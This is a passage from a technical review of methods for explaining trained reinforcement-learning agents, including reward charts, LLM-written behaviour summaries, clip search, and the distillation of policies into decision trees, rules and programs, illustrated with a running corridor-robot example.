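An earlier study by Anderson and colleagues, which Huber and colleagues describe, suggests that the format was not the only reason. The study also used still images for its saliency maps. Reward decomposition significantly improved people's descriptions of an agent's strategy, while saliency maps had a weaker effect that could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The accuracy of the maps may matter less than Septon and colleagues suggest, at least for ordinary users. If most participants ignored the maps, more accurate ones would have changed few answers.

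Septon and colleagues also admit that their task may have suited the charts too well. If a chart has one bar for speed and another for changing lanes, people can nearly read off which the agent prefers. In Pacman, the researchers had based the correct answers partly on the agents' Q-values, the same numbers that the charts displayed. Anderson's result suggests that reward decomposition can also help with a more open question. It is less clear that people could use the charts to predict what an agent would do in a new situation, since Septon and colleagues didn't ask them to.

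Participants who had the charts answered more accurately than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips, but the two groups were about equally confident and satisfied.

### Written summaries

SySLLM, the method in *From Actions to Words*, uses a large language model to turn recordings of an agent into a written summary. It works as follows:

1. Run the agent several times. The researchers used 50 runs for small grid environments and five for Crafter, a survival game with much longer runs.
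2. At every step, use a program called a captioner to describe in words what the agent observes and does. Store the captions with the reward and the number of the run.
3. Give the captions to the language model with a description of the task, and ask for a concise summary.
4. If the captions are too long for the model to process at once, divide them into parts, summarise each part and then summarise the summaries.
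5. Generate several candidate summaries. Convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the lists to find the centre.
6. Rank the candidates by their distance from the centre and keep the one in the middle of the ranking.

In *SySLLM*, which introduced the method, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) generated ten candidate summaries and kept the fifth closest to the centre. They reasoned that summaries near the centre make general statements, while those further out include more details that apply only in particular situations. This step rules out unusual summaries but doesn't check any of them against the agent, so a mistake shared by all ten candidates will also appear in the final summary. Summarising in stages could also lose rare events, since a fault that appears in one run out of hundreds could be dropped in any round of shortening.

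To assess the summaries, the researchers recruited six graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning. For each agent, three students watched two minutes of video and wrote their own summaries, following the same instructions as the language model. The researchers then broke all the summaries into single claims and compared them, counting 1 for a full match and 0.5 for a partial one. Averaged over eight agents, recall (the share of a student's claims that also appear in the SySLLM summary) was 0.840, and precision (the share of SySLLM's claims that the students supported) was 0.839.

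Precision and recall were both above 0.8 on average, but not consistently, contrary to what the paper states. Precision was 0.769 for an agent that avoids moving obstacles and 0.795 for one that finds its way past walls. Recall was below 0.8 for three agents and lowest, at 0.687, for one that efficiently fetches a key and unlocks a door. This was partly because the experts noticed different things. The summary covered 92% of one expert's claims about this agent but only 50% of another's.

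These scores measure agreement with people who had seen two minutes of play, so they are a fairly weak test of whether a summary describes the policy accurately. If the experts and the language model both overlooked a fault, neither score would fall.

### Does the text describe the agent or the task?

A language model could write a plausible summary from the task description alone. For example, anyone who knew the rules of the corridor would expect the robot to fetch the key and take it to the door. One SySLLM summary describes an agent as opening a red door before a blue one, "adhering to task constraints", which would be true of any agent that does the task properly.

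The best evidence that SySLLM describes the policy comes from three agents that all had to unlock a door. One could see a wide area, one could see only a 3 by 3 square, and one acted at random. Their summaries differ even though the task was the same. For example, the agent with the 3 by 3 view keeps to the wall on its right, while the random one repeatedly opens and closes doors and drops keys without using them.

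The random agent is only a partial check because its failure is obvious. It never unlocked the door, and its runs lasted the full 70 steps. A competent agent with one rare fault, like the corridor robot, would be a harder test. The experts' scores also exclude the random agent.

One agent in Crafter acts at random, and its summary shows that the model can describe traits an agent doesn't have. The summary lists "Predictable Behavior" as a trait, although the agent picks every action by chance and at most its poor results were predictable. It also attributes the agent's repeated mistakes to a failure to learn from the past. The experts nevertheless gave this summary a precision of 0.929, the highest of the eight.

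A summary also can't include anything that the captions leave out. The researchers wrote the captioning rules by hand for each environment, and Admoni and colleagues refined them by experiment. If the captions for the corridor didn't include the colour of the light, readers could learn from the summary that the robot sometimes gets stuck at position 4, but not when. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to anticipate what might matter, as with the lists of concepts for SCoBots. For more complex environments, *From Actions to Words* suggests using models that describe images, but their captions could contain errors.

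### Text compared with video

In a study using the three door-unlocking agents, 192 participants each watched two minutes of an agent, then rated SySLLM's text summary and the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video summary. The text scored higher on all eight measures of quality, and 75.5% of participants preferred it.

Each participant then saw only one kind of summary and, for each agent, had to match it to one of three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent. People who read the text were more confident about the short-sighted agent (p = 0.0008). Reward charts, by contrast, improved people's answers without making them more satisfied.

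The matching task can't show which kind of summary conveys more about an agent, because people with video summaries could look for similar movements, while people with text summaries had to imagine how a written strategy would look. Recognising an agent is also easier than predicting its next action, especially when one of the three agents moves at random.

One participant liked the text because it explained why the agent made turns that seemed random in the video. But the language model had to infer this reason from the captions, much as a viewer would from the clip. The text states it as fact, and nobody asked the participants to check whether it was right.

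### Letting people ask for clips

In all these studies, the researchers decided what people would see, but *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search for behaviour that interests them. The user chooses from menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. The system translates these choices into a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "at some point the agent moves down" or "the agent is always behind another car". It then converts the formula into a finite-state machine that checks each recorded clip step by step and accepts those that match.

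Even simple menus allow many queries. The version for a driving agent has five starting positions, five starting lanes, six final positions, five final lanes and 40 further combinations of conditions, which together allow 30,000 queries. The user can watch the results and refine the query. In Frogger, for example, Amitai and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes moved down for no apparent reason. A user could ask for clips in which the agent moves down even though the road immediately ahead is free.

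For the corridor robot, a user could ask for clips that start and end at position 4 with the key. A robot that works properly never returns to that position, so only runs in which it gets stuck would match, and the light would be red in all of them. If the user then excluded red lights, no clips would match. This would support the idea that the red light makes the robot get stuck, which the user could test by changing the light's colour and running the robot again.

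Amitai and colleagues report two user studies. In the first, people without a technical background could understand and write queries. In the second, people with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in an agent, and did better with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary. They also formed their own hypotheses about the agent and used the clips to test them. Finding faults suits a search tool, so the result may not apply to people who only want a first impression of an agent.

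ASQ-IT users don't have to guess at the start which situations matter, because they can follow up on anything odd they see. But an expert has to choose the terms in the menus. Like the methods that select clips, the system can only find recorded behaviour.

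## How are rules, decision trees and programs extracted from a trained agent?

Researchers usually obtain a rule-based explanation by distillation, which means fitting a tree, a set of rules or a program to the original policy's recorded decisions. The simplest method treats each decision as a separate example, as in training a classifier. This often fails because the fitted model's mistakes change which states come next.

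### How small errors grow

Suppose the corridor robot starts at position 3 without the key, under a green light, and we record the nine states of its run. We fit a tree that first tests the robot's position. At position 3 or higher, the tree sends the robot right. At positions 1 and 2, it sends the robot right with the key and left without it. The tree's action matches the robot's in eight of the nine states (89%), all but the first. But if the tree controls the robot, the robot walks from position 3 to the closed door and stays there without the key, for a return of 0. Its first wrong move takes it to position 4 without the key, a state the recording doesn't contain.

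*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse the surrogate can perform than the original policy. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let ε be the surrogate's error rate in the states that the original policy visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the surrogate's total cost exceeds the original's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because an error can happen at any of the T steps and can raise the cost of every step after it.

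With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the limit is 100² × 0.01 = 100. That is already the maximum possible for a run of 100 steps, so the limit guarantees nothing for a surrogate that is right 99% of the time. This is the worst case, but some tasks come fairly close to it. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each prediction in a sequence depends on the previous one. By his formula, an error rate of 1% leads to about 29 wrong predictions in a sequence of 100.

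Their solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), also collects the states that the surrogate reaches:

1. Run the original policy and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a surrogate to the records.
3. Run the surrogate. In each state it reaches, ask the original policy what it would do there.
4. Add these answers to the earlier records and fit a new surrogate to all of them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the surrogate that does best in a separate test.

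In the corridor, the second round would record positions 4, 5 and 6 without the key, where the original policy outputs "left". A tree that tests position first would now make four errors instead of one, so the fitting algorithm is much more likely to test for the key.

DAgger guarantees that the extra cost is at most about uTε, plus a constant. ε is the error rate of the best available surrogate on all the collected states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the original policy takes over immediately afterwards. Under a green light, a wrong turn in the corridor wastes at most two moves, so u is 2 if each move costs 1.

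| Method | Limit on extra cost | With ε = 0.01 and T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | T²ε | 100 |
| DAgger, u = 1 | Tε | 1 |
| DAgger, u = 2 | 2Tε | 2 |
| DAgger, u = 100 | 100Tε | 100 |

The improvement from T² to T therefore depends on whether the original policy can recover from the surrogate's mistakes. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u is as large as T and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation. The two error rates are also measured on different states, so a small tree might reach 1% error on the original policy's own runs but not on the wider range of states that DAgger collects.

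Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a person as the expert in a racing game and a planning program as the expert in Super Mario Bros. DAgger suits distillation even better, because the expert is then a neural network, which can choose actions for any number of states with little computation. But DAgger only adds states that the surrogates reach. The colour of the light in the corridor doesn't depend on what the robot does, so if the light is never red at the start of a run, repeating the process won't reveal the fault.

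### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that DAgger produces much larger decision trees than necessary because it treats all errors alike. In a task they constructed, counting errors would favour a surrogate that disagrees with the original policy in a tiny share of steps but earns nothing over one that disagrees much more often but earns almost the full reward.

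Their method, VIPER, uses the original policy's Q-values to tell serious errors from harmless ones. It gives each state the weight

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of the state under the original policy and the minimum runs over all actions. The weight is therefore the most that a wrong action could lose. It equals the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS whenever the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. VIPER then works as follows:

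1. Run the current policy, which is the original network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Label every state with the original policy's action and add it to the data.
3. Draw a new sample from all the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly splits the data by comparing one feature with a threshold.
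5. After a set number of rounds, return the best tree.

In the corridor, position 6 with the key has a weight of 0.190 and position 3 without it has a weight of 0.082. If both appear equally often in the data, the first will appear 2.3 times as often in the sample. If a network gives only action probabilities and no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability instead.

Bastani and colleagues prove that weighting removes the factor u from DAgger's limit, leaving Tε plus a constant, though ε now includes the weights. But the proof needs a loss function of a form that decision trees don't have, so for trees the method is a heuristic.

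The trees matched the original networks and earned the maximum reward on the Atari game Pong, a simplified Pong, and cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. All the trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, and VIPER's could be a tenth of the size of DAgger's. However, VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible for their performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

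The weighting helps a tree perform well, but it can make the tree a worse explanation. Suppose we give VIPER the true Q-values for the corridor robot. At position 4, with the key and a red light, the robot waits forever, so the state's value is 0. The worst action also has a value of 0, so the state's weight is 0. Every other state in a red run also has a weight of 0, because the robot always ends up stuck. VIPER would drop all the red runs from its sample and return the tree "with the key, go right; without it, go left". This tree is a better policy than the robot's because it opens the door under every colour of light, but anyone who read it as an explanation would not learn that the robot gets stuck when the light is red.

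If we use the robot's own mistaken Q-values instead, the weight at position 4 is 0.154, the same as under green. The robot also spends most of a red run at position 4, so the sample would contain many copies of that state and the tree would probably include the exception. So whether VIPER preserves a fault can depend on whether the original policy's Q-values contain the same mistake.

### Proving that a tree is safe

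This matters less for Bastani and colleagues, who wanted to replace the network with a tree they could prove safe. A tree uses simple comparisons to divide the states into regions and assigns one action to each. If the physics of the task is also simple, a program can check every possible state at once instead of testing a sample.

In the simplified Pong, a ball bounces around a box and a paddle at the bottom has to keep it from falling out. The state consists of five numbers: the ball's two coordinates, its two speeds and the paddle's position. The researchers wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within a fixed number of steps (40 with their settings), since it can then never fall out. They wrote the tree, the movement of the ball and the opposite of this claim as linear inequalities. A standard solver looks for values that satisfy them all. If there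 are none, the claim is proved; otherwise, the values it finds describe a starting state from which the tree loses.

The solver did find such a state, revealing a flaw that tests had missed even though the tree had played perfectly in them. Bastani and colleagues fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer, so their claim that the tree "provably never loses" applies only to the changed game.

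The proofs for the other tasks cover less. For cart-pole, the researchers used a linear approximation of the physics to check that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. They also calculated a range of starting states from which the system settles at its goal. For the Atari version of Pong, they had no equations for the game, so they could verify only that small changes to the input don't change the action, a property called robustness. They report that their methods for verifying trees are orders of magnitude more scalable than comparable methods for neural networks.

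### When is a tree readable?

A balanced decision tree with about 1,000 nodes has about 500 leaves, each corresponding to one rule. A reader can trace any one decision through nine comparisons, but the whole policy consists of all 500 rules. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees are explainable in that each decision can be traced, but that they lack simulatability because people can't do the computations themselves.

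Researchers have tried to shorten trees by putting more into each node. INTERPRETER, the method in the 2024 paper, allows tests that combine several features, such as whether 2x + 3y is greater than 1. This makes trees shallower, but Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, point out that such tests are harder to read than a simple comparison. In a soft decision tree, each node sends a state down both branches to different degrees, and all the paths contribute to the action, so the reader can't explain a decision by following one path. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Coppens and colleagues distilled a policy for a Mario game into soft decision trees. Deeper trees earned more reward but were harder to understand, and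 none matched the original network.

The features also limit how readable a tree can be. VIPER needs a short list of meaningful numbers as input. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used a symbolic description of the game instead of the pixels. They consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems because most verification needs such a description anyway. Someone still has to provide it, as with the object extractor in SCoBots.

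### Programs instead of trees

A decision tree with a fixed action at each end point is awkward for an agent whose actions are amounts, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, because it would need a separate end point for every angle. A program can calculate the angle with a formula, such as "steer by half the distance from the centre line".

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma and colleagues write policies in a small programming language designed for the task. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes one of its main functions, `peek`, which reads a sensor's value from a record of past readings, so a program can react to changes over time. For example, `peek(h_RPM, -1)` gives the latest reading of the engine's speed in revolutions per minute. In this language, the corridor robot's usual strategy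 might be a program that goes right if the latest reading of the key sensor is "yes" and left otherwise.

The number of possible programs is enormous, and a small edit can change a program's behaviour completely, so researchers can't adjust a program gradually as they would a neural network. Verma and colleagues restrict the search with a sketch, a template that fixes the program's general shape and leaves gaps to fill in. Their algorithm, neurally directed program search, repeatedly changes the program to bring its actions closer to those of a trained network. Like VIPER, it uses DAgger, so the comparison includes states that the program itself reaches.

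The trained network makes the search for a program easier because it gives an action for every state. Without it, the algorithm would have to judge each program by its total reward, which doesn't show which line is at fault. But the program also copies the network's mistakes.

Verma and colleagues tested their method on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. According to *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a later paper on programmatic policies, TORCS provides up to 89 sensors, and the agent controls the accelerator, brake, clutch, gear and steering. The simulator's practice mode leaves out race-level strategy such as stopping for fuel. TORCS can give different results even with the same random seed, so a single lap is weak evidence that one controller is better than another.

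The programs are easier to read than a network, but they don't perform as well. McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, list Verma and colleagues' work among those that lose performance by adding interpretability, and Bastani and colleagues say that neural networks outperform programs of this kind even on cart-pole. This is a drawback if the program is meant to replace the network, and when the program is meant to explain the network, it is also a sign that the two behave differently. The sensors in TORCS already have names, so the researchers mainly had to supply the language and the sketch.

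### Answering "when do you do that?"

Most people who want to understand an agent have a particular question and don't need the entire policy. Hayes and Shah's method from 2017 answers questions such as "When do you wait?" and "What do you do when you have the key?" An expert first writes predicates, statements that are true or false in a given state. To answer the first question, the method collects all the recorded states in which the agent waited, lists the combinations of predicates that occur in them, and looks for the shortest logical description of that list.

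The shortening relies on one simple step. If two combinations differ in only one predicate, that predicate makes no difference and the two can be merged. Suppose the predicates for the corridor are "has the key", "is at position 4" and "the light is red", and the records include red runs as well as runs that start beyond position 4 with the key:

| Question | Combinations in the records | Shortest description |
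|---|---|---|
| When do you go left? | no key, with all four combinations of the other two | no key |
| When do you wait? | key, position 4, red | key and position 4 and red |
| When do you go right? | key, position 4, not red; key, elsewhere, red; key, elsewhere, not red | key and not red, or key and not at position 4 |

These three answers describe the policy perfectly, including the fault, but the result depends on the predicates. If the expert leaves out the light, the robot "waits when it has the key and is at position 4" but also "goes right when it has the key", and these answers contradict each other at position 4. If the only predicate is whether the robot is in the left half of the corridor, the robot goes both left and right in each half. Each answer then simplifies to "always", which doesn't explain when the robot chooses one action over another.

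Large sets of predicates also require much more computation. According to Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, the computation grows in proportion to 3ⁿ/n for n predicates, a factor that is about 5,900 for 10 predicates and 174 million for 20.

McCarthy and colleagues produce rules for the whole policy instead of answering individual questions. Their agent crosses a 5 by 5 grid to a goal while avoiding lava. It acts on an image of the whole grid and succeeds in 97% of runs. The rules use only the 3 by 2 block of squares in front of the agent, with each square labelled as lava, wall, goal or empty. The researchers recorded 1,500 runs on new grids, then fitted Boolean decision rules, which take the form "if A, or if B and C, then turn", using an algorithm that balances accuracy against simplicity. One set of rules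 predicts whether the agent will turn or go forward, and another predicts the direction of the turn.

| Rule | Share of cases in which the agent did what the rule says |
|---|---|
| Lava ahead: turn | 99% |
| Wall ahead: turn | 58% |
| Wall on the left: turn right | 88% |
| Goal on the right: turn right | 100% |
| Lava ahead and ahead to the right: turn right | 85% |
| Lava ahead, empty squares on the left and ahead to the right: turn right | 69% |

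The rules predicted turns with 80% accuracy and the direction of turns with 84%. McCarthy and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent follows consistent rules. They also describe turning at a wall as a clear, intuitive rule that the agent should always follow, but the agent didn't turn in 42% of cases with a wall ahead. A few bad runs may account for much of this. The agent sometimes gets stuck until time runs out, and if it is pushing against a wall, every step counts as another case of breaking the rule. Someone who read only the rules would think the agent handles walls well, but failing to turn at them could be its most common fault.

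The choice of features may explain some of the other errors. The agent sees all 25 squares, so it can turn towards a goal on the far side of the grid. The rules use only six squares, which would not show the reason for such a turn.

McCarthy and colleagues suggest using the rules as guardrails, for example to stop the agent from moving forward when there is lava ahead. This would correct the agent in the 1% of cases where it breaks the first rule. But a person would have to decide whether the rule is right, since high agreement only shows that the agent usually follows it.

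### Testing textual rules by running them

Terra and colleagues measure how well a text explanation describes the policy by turning it into rules that can control the agent's task. They use a language model only to translate the user's question into a database query. When they had language models summarise the data, the models left some of it out and made mistakes.

One summariser replaces each number in a state with a level such as "low" or "high" and groups similar states with k-means. In each group, it keeps the most common combinations of levels and reports the features that have the same level in all of them. An expert can set the thresholds between levels. Otherwise, the method fits a small decision tree to each feature to find the values that best separate the agent's actions. These automatic thresholds generally gave more accurate rules, but they can conflict with how experts use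 the level names. For example, an engineer might call a signal "high" above 13 decibels, while the method sets the threshold at 10.

To run the text as rules, the researchers match the current state to the conditions listed for each action. If the conditions for several actions match, they choose the action that the agent took most often under those conditions. If none match, they use the nearest condition.

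Terra and colleagues compared their method with Hayes and Shah's on four tasks, using two levels for each feature. In cart-pole and Mountain Car, Hayes and Shah's method produced no explanation, because every combination of levels occurred with some action. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, both methods predicted only about 42% of actions correctly. Hayes and Shah's rules averaged 57 conditions, while Terra and colleagues' averaged 24.

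Rules could predict the agent's actions well and still perform poorly. In cart-pole, the rules with automatic thresholds agreed with the agent in 74% of states but earned only 15% of the highest return. Rules with thresholds at the median agreed slightly less often, in 72% of states, but earned 20%. Terra and colleagues explain that a few mistakes in critical states can decide the outcome. Their method also imitates only recordings of the original agent, without DAgger's extra rounds, so it has no examples of how to recover from the rules' own mistakes.

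The rules did best in Mountain Car. With adjusted thresholds, they agreed with the agent in 94% of states and reached the goal in some runs, using 63% of the time limit on average.

In the fourth task, from telecommunications, seven base stations serve 10,000 users, and an agent tilts each antenna up or down by one degree or leaves it alone. The reward depends on the strength and quality of the signal.

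| Controller | Agreement with the agent | Total reward per run |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 11.08 |
| Hayes and Shah's method, two levels | 72% | 10.54 |
| Terra and colleagues, two levels | 70% | 10.88 |
| Terra and colleagues, six levels | 79% | 9.94 |
| Terra and colleagues, six levels, adjusted for accuracy | 80% | 10.10 |

The two sets of six-level rules agreed with the agent more often than the two-level rules but earned less reward. The differences in reward are small, and Terra and colleagues don't report how much they vary between runs, so the ranking by reward may be due to chance. Still, an operator who wants to understand the agent could reasonably choose different rules from one who wants to replace it. The six-level explanations are also long, with 20 or more conditions, each of which can involve five measurements.

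### Inductive logic programming

Fixed levels make it hard to express relations, such as "a shelf is two squares to the north". Inductive logic programming can learn rules with variables for things like direction and distance. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a system called ILASP. For every recorded step, the researchers give ILASP the facts that were true in the state, the action the agent took and the available actions it didn't take. ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that produces the chosen actions and not the others. The researchers write the predicates themselves.

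In one of their tasks, two robots work in a simulated warehouse with 32 shelves. They have to bring requested shelves to a delivery point, and each robot sees three squares in every direction. One learned rule reads:

`right :- V1 >= 1; goal(east, V1); ego(g)`

Under this rule, the robot turns right if it is carrying a requested shelf and there is a delivery point at least one square to the east. Even short rules like this are easy to misread. Veronese and colleagues say that, under another rule, an empty-handed robot loads when it is directly below a requested shelf, but the rule as printed applies only when there are requested shelves to the east and south at a distance of 0.

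To measure how much of the behaviour the rules capture, they calculate an activation rate:

activation rate = steps where the agent took the action and the rules gave it ÷ steps where the agent took the action

The activation rate for the whole set of warehouse rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so even the final rules left most of the agents' actions unexplained. The rate also doesn't count steps where the rules give an action that the agent didn't take. For example, the rule "always go right" would have an activation rate of 100% for the corridor robot's moves to the right.

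The rules captured loading much better than movement. A robot can replace a right turn with three left turns, so its movements can vary while serving the same purpose, whereas loading a shelf has only one effect. On recordings from larger warehouses and from ones with fewer requested shelves, the same rules' rate for loading stayed fairly high, while their rates for movement fell. This suggests that some rules describe a skill that carries over to new settings, and that a single score for the whole set would hide those rules.

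### Simple formulas for different regions

Deproost and colleagues distil policies whose actions are continuous amounts. They divide the states into regions and give each one a linear function, a weighted sum of the state's features plus a constant. A set of points defines the regions, and each state belongs to the region of its nearest point, a division known as a Voronoi diagram. The method adds regions where it judges one function to be insufficient:

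1. Start with one region and fit its function to the original policy's recorded actions.
2. Within each region, find the states that are more than a minimum distance from its point.
3. Use the original agent's Q-values to score the action that the function would take in each of these states, and select the states with the lowest scores.
4. Group the selected states and make the centre of each group the point of a new region.
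5. Reassign all the states to their nearest points, fit the functions again and repeat.

Deproost and colleagues intend the Q-values to measure how much worse the surrogate's actions are than the original's. But unlike VIPER's loss, step 3 as they describe it doesn't subtract the value of the original action, so a state can score badly just because the agent is far from its goal. In the corridor, moving left from position 6 without the key is correct, but its Q-value is only 0.31 because the door is still 12 moves away. The method would add a region for that state before one for position 5 with the key, where moving left is a mistake but has a Q-value of 0.73.

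The researchers tested the method on four tasks and compared it with a version that places new points at random. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Task | Return, original | Return, Q-value method | Return, random points | Functions, Q-value method | Functions, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
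| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

In the first three tasks, the functions came close to the original policy's return. The version that used Q-values got returns similar to the version that used random points, with roughly a third to a half as many functions. Deproost and colleagues conclude that using Q-values reduces the number of functions needed, but they didn't limit the random version to the same number, so it may have added more regions than it needed. For the walker, neither version came close to the original policy's return.

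With few regions, the functions can be quite informative. In one run on Mountain Car, the method found three. The function for the bottom of the valley is

force = −1.846 × position + 39.945 × velocity − 1.567

At a position of −0.573, a stationary car gets a force of about −0.5, which pushes it left, away from the goal. If the car is moving right at 0.02, the force is about +0.3. The same formula therefore sends the car up the left slope first and then speeds it up on its way back. Near the top of the right-hand hill, another function always applies a force of 1 to the right.

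This method doesn't need hand-written predicates, because its functions use the simulator's own measurements. That works for a car with a position and a velocity, but the walker has 24 features, so 117 functions contain about 2,900 numbers for each of its controls. The borders between regions are also hard to describe, since they depend on the distances to all the nearby points. In the Mountain Car example, the three regions are nearly parallel strips, probably because velocities are numerically much smaller than positions and barely affect the distance. Measuring velocity in different units would move the borders, even though the original policy stayed the same.

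## Can an agent be trained as rules or a program from the start, and at what cost?

Distillation leaves developers with two policies, the network that controls the agent and the surrogate that people read. The alternative is to train a single readable policy and let it control the agent. Cynthia Rudin (2019) is the researcher most closely associated with this position in machine learning generally, and *SPOT* (2025), a paper on training decision trees as policies, argues for it in reinforcement learning. Explanations added to a finished network can be incomplete or misleading, so training a policy that people can understand is more direct in high-stakes uses. If the corridor robot ran on its four-line table, for example, the mistake in the last line would be a real fault in the robot's policy, not a possible error in a surrogate, and a reader could fix it by changing "wait" to "right".

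The usual objection is that readable policies are harder to train and may perform worse. Rudin accepts that they are harder to train. According to *SPOT*, she called optimising sparse logical models, such as decision trees, the foremost grand challenge in interpretable machine learning. This is hard because the number of possible trees grows very quickly with depth. The corridor allows 12 simple tests: one for the key, six for the position and five for the light. With these tests, there are about 140,000 ways to fill in a full tree with two levels. The robot's policy needs three levels, for which there are about 235 billion ways.

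### Why trees resist gradient training

Neural networks don't need such a search because developers can train them with gradients. They calculate how a slight change in each weight would affect the return, then adjust all the weights a little in the direction that increases it.

Slightly changing a threshold in a decision tree usually doesn't change the tree's decisions. For example, the tree from the previous section that sends the robot right from position 3 without checking for the key earns a return of 0. If its threshold is 2.5, raising it to 2.9 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which way to move the threshold. Once the threshold passes 3, the robot fetches the key and the return jumps to 0.43.

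Soft decision trees, also called differentiable trees, remove the jump because each state goes partly down both branches. The share that goes down the "yes" branch is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β · x − φ)))

where x is the list of features, β gives each feature a weight, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharp the split is. Suppose the robot's first test uses only position, and α and the weight are both 1. With a threshold of 2.5, the robot goes right from position 3 with a probability of 62%. A threshold of 2.9 lowers this to 52%, so training can now follow the improvement.

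The problem returns when we turn the soft test back into a plain yes/no comparison so that someone can read the tree. If training stops at 2.9, the robot with the soft test turns left often enough to eventually reach the key and open the door. With the yes/no comparison, it always goes right from position 3 and never opens the door.

### Soft trees made hard after training

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained soft trees as policies and then converted them into ordinary decision trees. They first compared two training methods on a chain of four states, where the best threshold was 2.5. With Q-learning, the updates cancelled out at five thresholds, only one of which was the best. With policy-gradient training, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, the updates cancelled out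 at only one threshold, about 2.47. The team therefore used PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm.

The conversion keeps only the feature with the highest weight in each node, rescales the threshold to match, and gives each end point its single most probable action. The table shows the average rewards of the best agents (higher is better). The soft trees had at most 32 end points. The last column is for ordinary trees fitted to recordings of the best agent in each task.

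| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Soft tree made hard | Tree fitted to recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88.0 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

The conversion barely affects performance on cart-pole and reduces it slightly in wildfire tracking, where two drones follow spreading fires. On Lunar Lander, the good performance is lost entirely. Silva and colleagues nevertheless describe the converted trees as competitive with the best network on both cart-pole and Lunar Lander.

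A soft tree for cart-pole shows how a node can lose its function. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, print one whose first node favours "yes" when this sum is above 0:

−1.14 × cart position − 0.30 × cart velocity + 0.94 × pole angle + 0.11 × pole velocity + 0.99

Silva and colleagues' rule, as written, would keep the pole angle because it has the highest weight. The test would become "pole angle above −1.05", which would always be true because a run ends once the pole leans by about 0.2 radians.

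When Marton and colleagues repeated the conversion on cart-pole, the hard trees averaged 128, far below the 499.5 in the table. Silva and colleagues had converted their best agents, whereas Marton and colleagues averaged over five training runs and used deeper trees. Both differences may have contributed to the gap, but the result suggests that developers can't rely on the conversion even in an easy task. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) describes a gentler approach that adds a penalty during training so that a few features dominate each node.

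### Making each question an action

In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) still train a neural network, but they change the task so that the network can only learn a decision tree. Before each move, the agent receives only the range of possible values for each feature. It can either move or test whether a feature is above some value. The result narrows that feature's range, and all the ranges reset after the next move. Since the agent acts only on the ranges, each test corresponds to an internal node of the tree and each move to a leaf.

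For example, suppose a value is 1 if the robot has the key and 0 if it doesn't. The range starts as 0 to 1, and the robot checks whether the value is above 0.5. If it isn't, the range becomes 0 to 0.5 and the robot moves left. If it is, the range becomes 0.5 to 1 and the robot moves right.

To extract the tree, the researchers give the network the starting ranges and record the question it outputs. They repeat this with the ranges that follow from each answer until every branch ends in a move. The tree does exactly what the network does, so it can replace the network. Each question carries a small penalty, which favours short trees. The tree for a well-trained corridor robot would not include a question about the light, because the best move never depends on it.

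This task is hard to learn because the agent returns to the starting ranges after every move, so its next observation is the same whether the move was good or bad. Topin and colleagues therefore train a second Q-function that receives the full state, while the policy still receives only the ranges. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) treats the problem as partially observable for the same reason.

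Topin and colleagues compared their trees with VIPER's and with the best possible reward, not with a neural policy:

- **Cart-pole, in a version with a maximum of 200:** trees with two levels of tests averaged between 198.7 and 200.
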